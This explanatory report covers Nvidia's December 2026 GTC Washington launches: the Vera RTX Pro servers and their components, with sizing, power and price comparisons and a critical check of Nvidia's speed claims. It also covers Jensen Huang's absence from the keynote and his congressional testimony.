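# Nvidia's December 2026 launches in Washington: Vera RTX Pro servers, agent tools, US manufacturing and research platforms

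## The event in Washington and what was launched

GTC (GPU Technology Conference) is the developer conference of Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips. Nvidia held its second GTC of 2026 in Washington from 30 November to 3 December, after one in California in March. It set aside the first day for workshops and the other three for talks and an exhibition, in the Ronald Reagan Building and International Trade Center and at other venues across the city (Nvidia, 2026). The company invited developers, researchers, industry partners, public sector staff and policymakers. The programme included policy discussions on cybersecurity and on rebuilding American industry, as well as product talks.

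The main hardware launch was the Vera RTX Pro server, a standard-sized machine that combines Nvidia's general-purpose processor with its graphics chips. Nvidia also announced software for AI agents, AI systems that run on local machines, plans for American factories, and platforms for work on energy, robotics, medicine and quantum computing.

Nvidia changed its terminology during the autumn, which can confuse readers. *Jensen Huang To Lead NVIDIA GTC Washington Keynote With New AI Reveals* (Lilly, 2026) quoted the September description of the conference, which said the event would show how AI helps drive the US economy. By December Nvidia had replaced "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence", and had hardly changed the rest of the sentence. The new term does not refer to a separate class of product.

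### The keynote that Huang did not give

Nvidia had planned the event around Jensen Huang, its co-founder and chief executive. In mid-September the company announced on social media that "the leather jacket", his usual stage dress, would return to Washington on 1 December, and the event description quoted by Lilly listed his keynote first among the attractions. *Jensen Huang still scheduled for Nvidia's GTC event* (Combs, 2026) reported that he was still billed as keynote speaker on 10 November. By the end of the month the event pages no longer included his name or any keynote, according to Free Press Journal's *Jensen Huang Dropped From Nvidia GTC Washington Speaker Lineup*, which drew on the trade paper DigiTimes. Nvidia's own page supports this, since it still has the sentence about what the conference would feature, but without the keynote.

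Instead, the company offered sessions by four executives, Ian Buck, Justin Boitano, Kari Briski and Rev Lebaredian. The sessions covered infrastructure, security, open models, agents and "physical AI", meaning AI that controls machines such as robots. Buck, vice president for hyperscale and high-performance computing, also briefed the press on the announcements beforehand.

Nvidia did drop the keynote, but the reason is less certain. Free Press Journal attributes the decision to a clash with Huang's appearances before Congress, though that explanation comes from press reports, not from Nvidia. The dates make it plausible, since Huang spent most of 1 December, the day planned for the keynote, answering questions from House committees. He had also been out of his job for part of November and had withdrawn from other conferences, so the clash may not be the only reason. He still came to the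 event. Betz (2026), in *Jensen Huang makes surprise appearance at Nvidia developer conference*, reports an unscheduled visit on 2 December, and Euronews' *Nvidia CEO makes surprise appearance at Washington conference* (2026) reports that he joined a panel on safety and security.

Huang had resigned on 12 November after reports of extramarital affairs, one with a woman whom US intelligence reportedly suspects of working for China. Eleven days later the board unanimously reinstated him. Its chair had told investors only days earlier that it did not intend to bring him back (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). The company said that "senior levels of the United States government" had given the board input, and that this made it confident he posed no national security risk.

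On 1 December two House committees questioned Huang behind closed doors for nearly twelve hours, in part about Nvidia chips that may have reached China in breach of US export controls. NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026) summarises the transcript. Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company where the woman had been an executive. US authorities are investigating Megaspeed for smuggling chips to China, which it denies. Huang testified that Nvidia's visits to Megaspeed's sites had found no evidence of smuggling, and that he had never thought the woman was a spy. At a public Senate hearing two days later he said he did believe that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but that Nvidia had not knowingly sold to anyone who diverted them. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) also quotes a Justice Department official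 as saying that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. NPR reports that Nvidia has told the Securities and Exchange Commission that its internal investigation found "material weaknesses" in its financial controls. As a result, it is delaying its quarterly filings, which matters to anyone considering Nvidia as a supplier.

### Processors, servers and racks

A CPU, or central processing unit, is the general-purpose processor that runs a computer's operating system and most ordinary software. It has a modest number of powerful cores, and each works quickly through its own sequence of instructions, even when the next step depends on the result of the last. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, has thousands of simpler arithmetic units that apply the same operation to many numbers at once. Engineers developed it to compute the colours of millions of pixels, but the design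 also suits AI, which consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 tables gives a million results, none of which depends on any other, so a GPU can compute many of them at once. A program gains almost nothing from a GPU if it must read each line of a file to determine how to process the next.

Every CPU has an instruction set, the fixed list of operations it can carry out and the binary codes that stand for them. Intel and AMD build server CPUs for the x86 instruction set, while Nvidia's Vera uses Arm. A compiler turns readable source code into the codes of one instruction set, so a program compiled for x86 will not run directly on an Arm chip. Someone has to recompile it from source or run it through software that translates the instructions, which usually makes it run slower. Nvidia describes Vera as its first fully custom CPU for data centres. Its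 predecessor, Grace, used an off-the-shelf design from the company Arm.

A server is a computer that does work for other computers over a network. Data centres stack servers in racks, which are metal cabinets of standard width, and measure each server's height in units of 1.75 inches, so a "2U" server is 3.5 inches tall. The Vera RTX Pro machines come in standard sizes, including 2U and 4U, so a company can install one alongside the servers it already owns. Nvidia's flagship, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is a single machine that fills a whole rack, with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and needs liquid cooling. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia Puts Enterprise Pressure On Intel, AMD With Vera RTX Pro Servers*, points out that the RTX Pro line is air-cooled and draws much less power, which suits companies short of space, cooling or electricity.

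Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Cisco are original equipment manufacturers (OEMs), the companies that assemble and sell the finished servers. Nvidia supplies the chips and validates the systems. Customers will therefore get their actual prices and delivery dates from the OEM, whatever Nvidia announces.

This kind of hardware is of little use without software written for it. CUDA is Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs, and CUDA-X is a collection of libraries built on CUDA. A library is ready-made code that other programs can call. For example, an engineer's simulation program might call a CUDA-X library to solve a large set of equations. The library splits the work into thousands of pieces, runs them on the GPU and returns the answer. Only programs that call these libraries benefit, so an accounting package that never uses them runs on the CPU, no faster than it would without a GPU.

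### Models, inference and agents

The AI systems at issue are mostly language models. A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model is good at continuing text. If the developer publishes the weights for download, the model is called open, and a company can run it on its own machines, adapt it, and keep its data in-house. The developer of an open model may still release it under a restrictive licence and keep the training data private. The developer of a closed model does not publish the weights, so customers send their requests to the developer's service or to a cloud company that hosts the model.

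Running a trained model is called inference. The software first splits the user's text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and then works in two stages that place different demands on the hardware.

In the first stage, prefill, the model processes the whole prompt. The GPU can work on all the tokens together because they are already available, and for long prompts the speed usually depends on how much arithmetic the GPU can do per second. Prefill also stores intermediate results for each token in the key-value cache, so the model doesn't have to recompute them later.

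In the second stage, decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on the ones before it. For every token the GPU has to fetch the model's weights from memory again, along with the cache. The arithmetic per token is small and the fetching is large, so the speed of the memory usually sets the pace. A rough ceiling for a single user is

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ data read per token.

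If a model reads 50 gigabytes of weights for each token and the memory delivers 1,000 gigabytes a second, an answer cannot come faster than 20 tokens a second, however fast the processor is. Operators partly offset this limit by serving many users in one batch, since one pass over the weights can produce a token for each of them. Prefill largely determines how long a user waits for the first word, and decode determines how fast the rest appears. A speed claim for an inference system therefore means little without knowing which stage it describes and how many users are served at once.

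An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps by using tools such as files, code, web searches and other programs. For example, a model fixing a software bug reads the error message and writes a command to open a file. Ordinary software around the model runs the command and adds the file's contents to the prompt. The model then proposes a change and issues a command to test it. The software adds the result to the prompt, and the loop continues until the test passes or the agent stops without a fix. This loop makes agents risky because the commands can also delete files or send data out of the company.

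This division of labour is Nvidia's case for selling its own CPU with its GPUs. The model runs on the GPU, but the commands, the tests and the traffic between them mostly run on the CPU, so a slow CPU leaves an expensive GPU idle. How much a faster CPU helps depends on the task. If an agent spends 70 seconds on inference and 30 on its tools, a CPU that runs the tools twice as fast cuts the total from 100 seconds to 85, and no CPU, however fast, could cut it below 70.

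### What a buyer can get, and when

The server and the new Nemotron model, the two launches with dates, were not yet on sale when the conference closed. According to Martin, the servers are due in the first half of 2027. *Nvidia touts data center contributions to the economy* (Takahashi, 2026) reports the factory and training plans from Buck's briefing. The last two rows of the table list older products that customers can buy in the meantime.

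| Product or plan | What it is | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vera RTX Pro servers | Standard-sized servers with Vera CPUs and two or eight RTX Pro Blackwell GPUs | Dated: first half of 2027, from Cisco, Dell, HPE, Lenovo and others |
| Nemotron 4 Super | Open model from Nvidia | Dated: early 2027 |
| DSX Pod | Container for building AI data centres | Planned: Foxconn is to be the first manufacturer, in Houston |
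| Courses and certificates | Training for data-centre workers, with colleges and trade unions | In preparation with partners |
| RTX Pro servers with Intel or AMD CPUs | The existing x86 version of the line | Available now; on the market since 2025 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Liquid-cooled rack with 72 GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs | Available now; launched before the conference |

The table leaves out the agent software, local systems and research platforms because their release terms differ too much to summarize in one line each.

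The servers are expected from several manufacturers in the first half of 2027, so it would be unwise to plan a project around January. A company that needs a machine sooner can buy the x86 version. So far, a company that wants Vera has had to buy a whole rack, either the NVL72 or one that holds only Vera CPUs. The new servers will remove that requirement. Nvidia's CPU business is already large. Martin reports that Nvidia expects $20 billion from CPU sales this year and thinks it can more than double that next year, while Intel's data centre revenue, most of it from CPUs, is heading for about $27 billion.

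## Choosing a server: what a Vera RTX Pro machine contains

In a Vera RTX Pro server, the Vera CPUs run an agent's commands. The GPUs run tools written for GPUs, such as simulation software, and can also run the agent's model. Nvidia presents the server mainly as a machine for the tools that agents use. The model can also run elsewhere, such as in a cloud service.

### The Vera processor

Vera has 88 Nvidia-designed cores, called Olympus. Much of the code that agents run, such as Python scripts and compilers, is a long chain of small steps with many decisions that depend on, for example, whether a file exists or a test fails. Waiting for the outcome of each decision would take too long, so a core predicts which way the program will go and works ahead. A wrong prediction wastes that work. Nvidia says in its technical description of the chip that Olympus uses a neural predictor to improve these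 predictions and can decode ten instructions per clock cycle. By the company's figures, Olympus completes up to 50% more instructions per cycle than the core in Grace.

Each core can run two threads, or sequences of instructions, at the same time, so one CPU handles 176. In most server CPUs, the two threads compete for the same parts of the core, and a busy thread slows the other. Nvidia reserves more of the core for each thread, which it calls spatial multithreading. An agent's script can run on one thread while the other writes logs or handles network traffic. This design should make response times steadier when many agents share a machine.

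Cores also lose time waiting for data, so Vera keeps recently used data in three levels of cache, which is small, fast memory on the chip. According to *NVIDIA Vera CPU Is Architected For The Agentic AI Era* (Mujtaba, 2026), each core has 64 kilobytes for instructions, 96 kilobytes for data and 2 megabytes for both, and all 88 cores share another 164 megabytes. The cores and the shared cache are on a single piece of silicon. Many x86 server CPUs are made of several smaller pieces, and data takes longer to move between them. Vera's memory controllers and input and output circuits are on separate pieces, as ServeTheHome points out, so Nvidia's term "monolithic" applies only to the computing part.

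Vera's main memory is LPDDR5X, a low-power type common in phones and laptops. Nvidia's datasheet lists up to 1.5 terabytes per CPU and up to 1.2 terabytes a second of bandwidth, or about 14 gigabytes a second per core when all cores are busy. Grace had at most 480 gigabytes of memory and 512 gigabytes a second of bandwidth. Manufacturers usually solder this type of memory to the board, but Vera's comes in replaceable modules called SOCAMM. The bandwidth claim has some independent support. Roach (2026), in *Nvidia and Oracle bring Vera CPU instances online in multi-gigawatt deployment*, reports that Tom's Hardware tested a Vera server and found that it had much higher memory bandwidth than a server with two Intel Xeon 6 CPUs.

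This memory holds agents' sandboxes, the closed-off environments in which their commands run. It can also hold the key-value cache of an agent that is waiting for a tool to finish, which frees GPU memory for another agent.

### The GPUs and their link to the CPU

The GPU in the larger version is the RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, a plug-in card from the generation before Rubin. It has 96 gigabytes of its own memory, according to *GPU SuperServer SYS-422GA-NRT-01-G2*, Supermicro's data sheet for an Intel-based server with the same card. The card can render graphics as well as run AI models, so it suits an agent that operates design or engineering software.

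The CPUs and GPUs exchange data over PCIe, the standard connection for plug-in cards. Nvidia's much faster link, NVLink-C2C, which it lists at 1.8 terabytes a second for Vera, joins the two CPUs to each other in this server. Vera has this link to a GPU only when the GPU is a Rubin. The specification of a smaller Vera server, Supermicro's *ARS-222GL-NR*, lists PCIe 5.0 with 16 lanes between the CPU and the RTX Pro cards. That connection can carry about 64 gigabytes a second in each direction. Vera supports the faster PCIe 6, but a PCIe link runs at the speed of its slower end.

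The link's speed matters most when large amounts of data cross it often. If the model fits in GPU memory, its weights cross once, and 60 gigabytes take about a second. Bringing back a stored key-value cache of 10 gigabytes takes about 0.16 seconds, a negligible delay after a software test that ran for half a minute. If the model is too big for GPU memory and the software has to fetch 50 gigabytes of weights from CPU memory for every token, PCIe limits a single user to little more than one token a second. NVLink-C2C, at about 900 gigabytes a second each way, would allow about 18. A buyer should therefore choose a model that fits in GPU memory and not rely on the CPU's large memory to hold extra weights.

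### Network card, data processor and frame

The ConnectX-9 network card carries the agent's requests to databases and other servers, and connects the GPUs of machines working on the same job. In an eight-GPU server, PCIe switches help connect these parts. Eight GPUs with 16 lanes each would use 128 of the two Vera CPUs' 176 lanes, and eight fast network ports would need more than the remaining 48. With a switch, a GPU and a network port can share one connection to the CPU and pass data directly to each other.

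BlueField-4 is a data processing unit (DPU), a processor that takes over network, storage and security work from the CPU. When an agent requests a file from shared storage, the DPU can handle the transfer and encryption while the CPU cores keep running the agent's programs. An operator can also put firewall rules on the DPU, where code an agent runs on the CPU cannot easily change them.

MGX is Nvidia's modular server design. Manufacturers combine standard sections for CPUs, GPUs and networking instead of designing each machine from scratch. Owners may also find later repairs and upgrades easier. For example, technicians can service or upgrade the CPU and GPU sections of ASUS's 2U XA P2N-E2 server separately, according to *Сервер ASUS XA P2N-E2 для агентного ИИ оснащён двумя чипами NVIDIA Vera* (2026), a report on the Russian trade site ServerNews.

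### Two GPUs or eight

The ASUS machine is a small, two-GPU version. It has two Vera CPUs, slots for two double-width GPUs, air cooling and four 2,000-watt power supplies. It weighs about 40 kilograms.

Both versions have two CPUs with a total of 176 cores, so the small version has 88 cores per GPU and the large one has 22, compared with 44 in the Vera Rubin NVL72. For its all-CPU rack, Nvidia counts about one agent environment per core. At that ratio, either version could run about 176 environments at once. The small version is better suited to an agent that spends most of its time compiling and testing code, which needs many cores and may leave a GPU idle. The large version, with eight GPUs, makes more sense if the model runs on the machine or the tools are simulations that use the GPU heavily.

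Giga Computing, a subsidiary of the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte, showed one of the first large versions in Washington. TechPowerUp's *Giga Computing Unveils New NVIDIA Vera RTX PRO Server* reprints the company's specification:

| Part | Giga Computing XV45-VC0-AS1 |
|---|---|
| Size and design | 4U, rack-mounted, MGX |
| CPUs | Two Vera, with 176 cores and 352 threads in total |
| Link between the CPUs | NVLink-C2C, up to 900 GB/s |
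| Main memory | Up to 3 TB of LPDDR5X in 16 SOCAMM slots, 32 channels, up to 9,600 million transfers a second |
| GPUs | Up to eight RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell Server Edition |
| Network | ConnectX-9, with eight Ethernet or InfiniBand ports of up to 400 Gb/s |
| Internal connections | PCIe 6 switches |
| DPU | BlueField-3 |
| Storage | Eight E1.S solid-state drive bays; drives can be swapped while the machine runs |
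| Power supplies | Four of 3,200 W, redundant, 80 Plus Titanium |
| Cooling | Air, with ten 80 mm fans |
| Security | Hardware-level confidential computing, which protects data while programs use it |

Two entries differ from Nvidia's own specifications. Nvidia gives 1.8 terabytes a second for the link between two CPUs, twice Giga Computing's number, probably because it counts both directions. The difference in the DPU is harder to explain, since Martin lists BlueField-4 as part of the Vera RTX Pro line but Giga Computing names the older BlueField-3. A buyer who needs BlueField-4 may want to have the model number written into the quotation.

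Giga Computing also says that eight GPUs give twice the "CapEx efficiency per GPU" of two, which presumably means half the purchase cost per GPU. The reasoning is that the cost of the CPUs, memory and case is spread over more GPUs. Suppose that a GPU costs *G* and the rest of the machine costs *B* in both versions. The cost per GPU is then *B*/2 + *G* with two GPUs and *B*/8 + *G* with eight. The first is double the second only if *B* = 4*G*, meaning that the rest of the machine costs as much as four GPUs. That is possible with terabytes of memory at current prices, but much less likely with little memory. A company that keeps only three of the eight GPUs busy will not get the saving.

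### What fits in an eight-GPU machine, and what it draws

Eight cards with 96 gigabytes each provide 768 gigabytes of GPU memory, and two provide 192. The memory a model's weights need equals the number of weights, or parameters, times the bytes per weight. Developers often train models with 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight. Operators can round the weights to 8 or 4 bits to save space, usually with some loss of accuracy. The table gives the approximate size of the weights and the smallest hardware that can hold them.

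| Parameters | 16 bits each | 8 bits each | 4 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 60 GB, one card | 30 GB, one card | 15 GB, one card |
| 70 billion | 140 GB, two cards | 70 GB, one card | 35 GB, one card |
| 400 billion | 800 GB, does not fit | 400 GB, eight-GPU machine | 200 GB, eight-GPU machine |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB, does not fit | 1,000 GB, does not fit | 500 GB, eight-GPU machine |

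The key-value caches need space too. A trillion-parameter model at 4 bits leaves about 268 gigabytes for them, which many agents with long histories can use up. The 768 gigabytes are also split among eight cards with 96 gigabytes each. The software must divide a larger model among several cards, which then exchange intermediate results over PCIe for every token. A 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits fits on one card with 26 gigabytes to spare, so the machine can run eight independent copies, each serving its own group of agents.

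A machine with eight GPUs and two CPUs would draw an estimated 7 kilowatts at full load. *NVIDIA's Beastly RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Packs 84GB GDDR7* (Lilly, 2026) gives a board power of 600 watts for the closely related RTX Pro 5500. If the RTX Pro 6000 draws the same, eight cards need 4,800 watts. Operators can set each Vera CPU to between 250 and 450 watts, so two need at most 900. Fans, network cards, drives and conversion losses would add 1,000 to 1,500 watts. By the same method, a two-GPU machine would draw about 2.5 kilowatts.

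Giga Computing's four power supplies fit this estimate if one is a spare, since the other three deliver 9,600 watts. The reseller Source Code lists that arrangement for an Intel-based server with the same eight cards. If two are spares, the other two deliver only 6,400 watts, and the machine might have to slow down after a fault. Giga Computing says only that the supplies are redundant, so buyers would need to ask how many are spares.

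An ordinary air-cooled rack can therefore support one eight-GPU machine, and sometimes two. In the United States, a common 208-volt, 30-ampere three-phase circuit, loaded to the customary 80%, supplies about 8.6 kilowatts, enough for one machine. Two need about 14 kilowatts, which well-designed air cooling can handle, but many older server rooms allow only 5 to 10 kilowatts per rack. A standard 42-unit rack has space for ten 4U machines, but they would draw 70 kilowatts, far too much for ordinary air cooling, so most companies will reach the limits of power and heat well before they run out of space.

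### Vera did not come only in racks

Earlier announcements and tests show that Martin is wrong to write that Vera had been available only in racks until December. On 31 May Nvidia (2026) announced air-cooled servers with two Vera CPUs, due from the autumn, and named Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro among the manufacturers. HPE (2026) presented its model, the ProLiant DL394 Gen12, the next day. CRN, Martin's own publication, covered that server in *HPE’s Big Nvidia Vera CPU Bet*.

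The clearest evidence is Dell's schedule, which puts its single server before its rack. ServerNews' *Dell представила системы на NVIDIA Vera и первую стойку для инференса* (2026) gives October as the release date for the PowerEdge R8822, an air-cooled server with two Vera CPUs and space for up to four GPUs. Dell's rack of 256 Vera CPUs is due only in the first quarter of 2027. Single machines were also in use by October, when Tom's Hardware had one to test. Buck had delivered one to Anthropic and another to OpenAI in May, during Nvidia's publicity tour. Roach reports that Vera CPUs outside the NVL72 also became generally available to rent in Oracle's cloud in October.

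A company that wants Vera without GPUs therefore does not have to buy a rack or wait for the new line. It should still ask for a firm delivery date, because a release date does not guarantee stock. Nvidia says HPE's ready-made AI system, Private Cloud AI, will not include the Vera server until 2027. The December launch added a line that Nvidia validates with both Vera CPUs and RTX Pro GPUs, including an eight-GPU version. The two-GPU version already had a close forerunner in ASUS's October machine, which was designed for RTX Pro cards.

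### Comparing the four options

The closest alternative to a Vera RTX Pro server is the same kind of machine with Intel or AMD CPUs. HPE (2025) set 2 September 2025 as the shipping date for its first servers with the RTX Pro 6000. The Intel-based server that Source Code lists has eight of these cards and eight 400-gigabit-per-second network ports, the same as Giga Computing's, and its GPUs can hold the same models.

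The differences are in the CPU and its memory. IT Creations' *Supermicro GPU SuperServer 422GL-NR* describes an eight-GPU Intel server that takes CPUs of up to 500 watts each and up to 6 terabytes of memory, twice the maximum for two Vera CPUs. Two 500-watt CPUs draw 100 watts more than two Veras at their highest setting, a small difference in a 7-kilowatt machine. The case for Vera therefore depends on how fast it runs the agents' tools, which Nvidia claims is up to 1.8 times the speed of x86 CPUs.

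Digital Applied (2026), repeating Nvidia's figures, lists the NVL72 with 20.7 terabytes of GPU memory, 27 times as much as eight RTX Pro cards, and a fast network that links all 72 GPUs. The system suits companies that serve very large models to many users.

| Option | Cooling | Power | GPU memory | Likely use | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera RTX Pro server | Air | About 2.5 kW with two GPUs, 7 kW with eight (estimates) | 192 or 768 GB with RTX Pro 6000 cards | Agents whose tools use GPUs; small and medium models | First half of 2027 |
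| RTX Pro server with Intel or AMD CPUs | Air | About 7 kW with eight GPUs (estimate) | Up to 768 GB | The same, especially with existing x86 software | On sale since 2025 |
| CPU-only Vera server | Air or liquid | 0.5 to 0.9 kW for two CPUs, plus the rest of the machine | None, though some models accept GPUs | Sandboxes, code testing and data processing, with the model elsewhere | From autumn 2026 |
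| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Liquid | 9 to 16 kW for the CPUs alone; the GPUs need far more | 20.7 TB | Very large models with many users | Available now |

A company that calls a closed model over the internet and runs only the agents' commands in-house has little use for 768 gigabytes of GPU memory. A CPU-only server is enough unless the agents' tools need GPUs. A company that must keep both its model and its data on site needs the GPUs to run the model.

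Few prices are available, and Giga Computing announced its server without one. The closest comparison is a Supermicro machine with two Intel CPUs, four RTX Pro 6000 cards and 1 terabyte of memory. Rackables' *Supermicro SYS-422GA-NRT-01-G2* lists it at $109,179.20, or about $27,000 per GPU with the rest of the machine included. SHI's *Supermicro GPU SuperServer 422GA-NRT-01-G2* gives a recommended price of €157,956.46 for the same model. These prices differ so much that buyers still need a quotation. They should ask for the memory to be priced separately, because CRN's article on HPE reported that memory prices were rising, and a fully equipped Vera server holds three times as much memory as the Supermicro machine.

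## Checking the speed claims for the server

Nvidia advertises the Vera RTX Pro server as up to 200 times faster than x86 servers. The x86 servers in that comparison have no GPUs, and the claim covers only tools that already use the CUDA-X libraries. Most of the gain must come from the GPUs, which a buyer can also get with Intel or AMD CPUs. Nvidia claims that Vera is 1.8 times as fast as the x86 CPUs for some work. Even if that were true for all work, the GPUs would have to supply the remaining factor of 111.

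### What "up to 200x" leaves open

Nvidia gives the "up to 200" figure twice at the top of its announcement, but doesn't name an application, an x86 model or a number of GPUs there. Martin adds only the kinds of software: simulation, design, analytics, engineering and scientific computing. The figure is a best case, and a buyer can't tell how much lower the speedup would be for a typical program. It also depends on the number of GPUs. If Nvidia used eight and the work divided evenly among them, a two-GPU machine would reach about 50.

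Nvidia made similar comparisons before Vera. In 2025 it claimed that RTX Pro servers, which then came with Intel or AMD CPUs, were 18 times as energy-efficient as CPU-only 2U systems.

The useful comparison for a buyer is between two servers with the same RTX Pro cards, one with Vera and one with Intel or AMD CPUs. Martin notes that Nvidia's public materials do not include this comparison.

### Amdahl's law

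A program rarely runs entirely on the GPU. It also reads files, prepares data and writes results, and those steps stay on the CPU. Let *f* be the share of the original run time that the GPUs can take over, and *s* the factor by which they speed it up. If the original run takes 1 unit of time, the new one takes (1 − *f*) for the untouched part and *f*/*s* for the accelerated part. Dividing the old time by the new gives Amdahl's law:

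speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

A 100-minute engineering job might spend 90 minutes solving equations and 10 on everything else. At *s* = 200, the equations take 27 seconds and the rest still takes 10 minutes, so the whole job runs about 9.6 times as fast. If the equations originally take 99 of the 100 minutes, the job runs about 67 times as fast.

After acceleration, the first job spends nearly all its time on the CPU, so a faster CPU helps a great deal. If the new CPU is *c* times as fast, the first term becomes (1 − *f*)/*c*. The table uses *c* = 1.8, from Nvidia's claims, and *c* = 1.1, which is closer to what outside comparisons with AMD's fastest cores of 2024 suggest.

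| Share of run time accelerated 200 times | Speed-up with the old CPU | CPU 1.1 times as fast | CPU 1.8 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| 90% | 9.6 | 10.5 | 16.7 |
| 99% | 67 | 71 | 95 |
| 99.9% | 167 | 169 | 180 |

The second column approximates an x86 server with the GPUs added, and the last two columns approximate a Vera server with the same GPUs. For the 90% job, Vera contributes either about 10% or about 74%, depending on which value of *c* is right.

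If an agent spends 70% of its time on inference, even tools that run 200 times faster speed up the agent overall by a factor of only 1.4.

### Where the 1.8x comes from

Nvidia has made the 1.8x claim in two forms. In May it announced "1.8x faster task completion compared with x86 CPUs" without naming the x86 model or the tasks. In July it claimed up to 1.8 times the performance per core of AMD's EPYC 9755, a 128-core chip from 2024, on four kinds of work common in agents, such as running Python and compiling code. A white paper, whose text appears in GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera CPU Architecture*, documents the method behind the July claim.

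The measurements come from SPEC CPU 2026, a standard suite of test programs. Nvidia used the suite's SPECrate integer tests, which run many copies of a program at once and measure how much work the machine completes. It ran one copy per thread, 352 on two Vera CPUs and 512 on two EPYCs, and built the programs with the same GNU compiler and settings for both. Nvidia ran the tests itself on a reference system, so the scores count as estimates under SPEC's rules.

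Per-core comparisons don't account for the number of cores in each server. The two Veras have 176 cores in total and the two EPYCs have 256, so a per-core lead of 1.8 times shrinks to about 1.24 times for the whole server. Across all 14 programs in the integer suite, Vera scored 925 and the EPYC system 898, a lead of about 50% per core but only 3% per server.

The choice of rival also helped Vera. A chip with 128 cores has to run each one more slowly to stay within its power limit. According to ServeTheHome's *Diving Deeper on NVIDIA’s Vera CPU*, the EPYC 9755 reaches 4.1 gigahertz, while AMD's F-series chips, which it sells for fast individual cores, reach 5.0. When ServeTheHome's *Normalizing NVIDIA Vera Benchmarks to AMD EPYC Turin A Framework* used the official scores of an F-series chip, the 64-core EPYC 9575F, Vera's lead per core fell to between 6% and 10%.

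| Two-CPU system | Cores | SPECrate integer score | Score per core | Origin of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Vera | 176 | 925 | 5.3 | Nvidia's estimate |
| AMD EPYC 9755 (2024) | 256 | 898 | 3.5 | Nvidia's estimate |
| AMD EPYC 9755 (2024) | 256 | Over 1,000 | Over 3.9 | Official results |
| AMD EPYC 9575F (2024) | 128 | About 610 to 640, calculated from the score per core | 4.8 to 5.0 | Official results |
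| AMD Venice, 96-core | 192 | 1,210 | 6.3 | AMD's estimate |
| AMD Venice, 256-core | 512 | 2,070 | 4.0 | AMD's estimate |

The official EPYC 9755 systems beat Vera on total work and on many of the individual programs. Systems with AMD's denser 2024 chips, which have up to 192 cores, scored over 1,200. Even per core, the EPYC 9575F beat Vera on a few programs.

These official scores also have an advantage, because AMD used its own compiler, which gets more performance from its chips than the GNU compiler does. ServeTheHome sees merit in both methods, because Nvidia's is closer to how agents compile code today and companies often write official scores into their tenders.

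In the white paper's other comparisons, Nvidia reports 2.6 times the speed of AMD's 2024 generation on PageRank, which follows links through a large network and depends heavily on memory, but only 1.2 times the speed of the competition on the ClickHouse database. Nvidia also claims up to 50% lower delays when cores exchange data. That may help agents little, since ServeTheHome notes that their sandboxes generally use one to four cores. On an AMD EPYC, these fit within one cluster of neighbouring cores, where delays are slightly lower than Vera's, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia deep dives Vera CPU for AI data centers*.

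### Tests by others

Phoronix, a Linux benchmarking site, published the first outside tests in May. Its founder, Michael Larabel, ran them at Nvidia's headquarters, and Nvidia limited them to the uses it had designed the chip for. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia offers restricted access to Vera CPU* reports that he ran a small subset of his usual tests and could not measure power. He already used these programs to test servers.

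On average, Vera was 10% faster than the EPYC 9575F and 55% faster than Intel's 128-core Xeon 6980P, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera CPU With 88 Olympus “Arm” Cores Outperforms AMD EPYC*. Vera has 88 cores and the EPYC 9575F has 64, so the 10% lead is for the whole chip, not per core. Tom's Hardware adds that Vera did not win most tests outright. Large leads in a few, including ClickHouse and a set of Java programs, helped raise its average.

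The results for compiling software, a common job for coding agents, were mixed. A single Vera built a standard Linux kernel in about 20 seconds, the fastest time in the test. In a much larger kernel build, it beat every other single CPU but finished slightly behind servers with two EPYC 9575F or two EPYC 9755 chips, Digital Today reports. When Larabel compiled gem5, a program that simulates computer hardware, the EPYC 9575F was faster per core than Vera. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's first in-house CPU benchmarked, beats x86 and ARM chips alike* puts Vera nearly 20% ahead of any x86 chip per core in file compression and about level with EPYC in video encoding.

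Companies that run agents have reported larger gains. Coutand (2026), in *Vera Delivers the Best of Both Worlds*, a post on Nvidia's blog, lists six such tests:

- Perplexity, which runs an AI search service, completed agentic coding tasks 1.5 times as fast.
- DuckLabs measured about 1.5 times the median performance of an Intel Xeon 6 system on a standard set of database queries.
- Modal, a cloud company, got up to twice the sandbox throughput per core of comparable x86 hardware.
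- DeepInfra, which hosts AI models, measured up to 2.2 times the speed of the best x86 chip in its test at coordinating agents.
- ClickHouse ran its standard program, with no tuning for Vera, and took first place on its own hardware ranking.
- Daytona started 1,000 sandboxes in 10.8 seconds, against 88.4 on x86.

Nvidia chose which results to list. Perplexity's result is the most relevant for a buyer because it concerns agents' actual tasks. However, Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Aims Vera Rubin at Agentic Post-Training With Proven CoreWeave Results* shows that the baseline was Perplexity's existing x86 production environment, which may be slower than a new x86 server. Daytona's eightfold gain is far larger than any difference in core speed in the other tests, so something else, such as storage or how the software creates sandboxes, probably contributed.

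Coutand also gives two figures from Nvidia's model of a 100-megawatt data centre. In the model, Vera supports 1.6 times as many agents per watt as the fastest x86 CPU, and runs each agent twice as fast as the most energy-efficient x86 CPU. Both comparisons favour Vera, because the fastest chip's designers gave up some efficiency and the most efficient chip's designers gave up some speed. A buyer should also ask for Vera's speed against the fastest chip and its agents per watt against the most efficient one.

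### Newer chips from AMD and Intel

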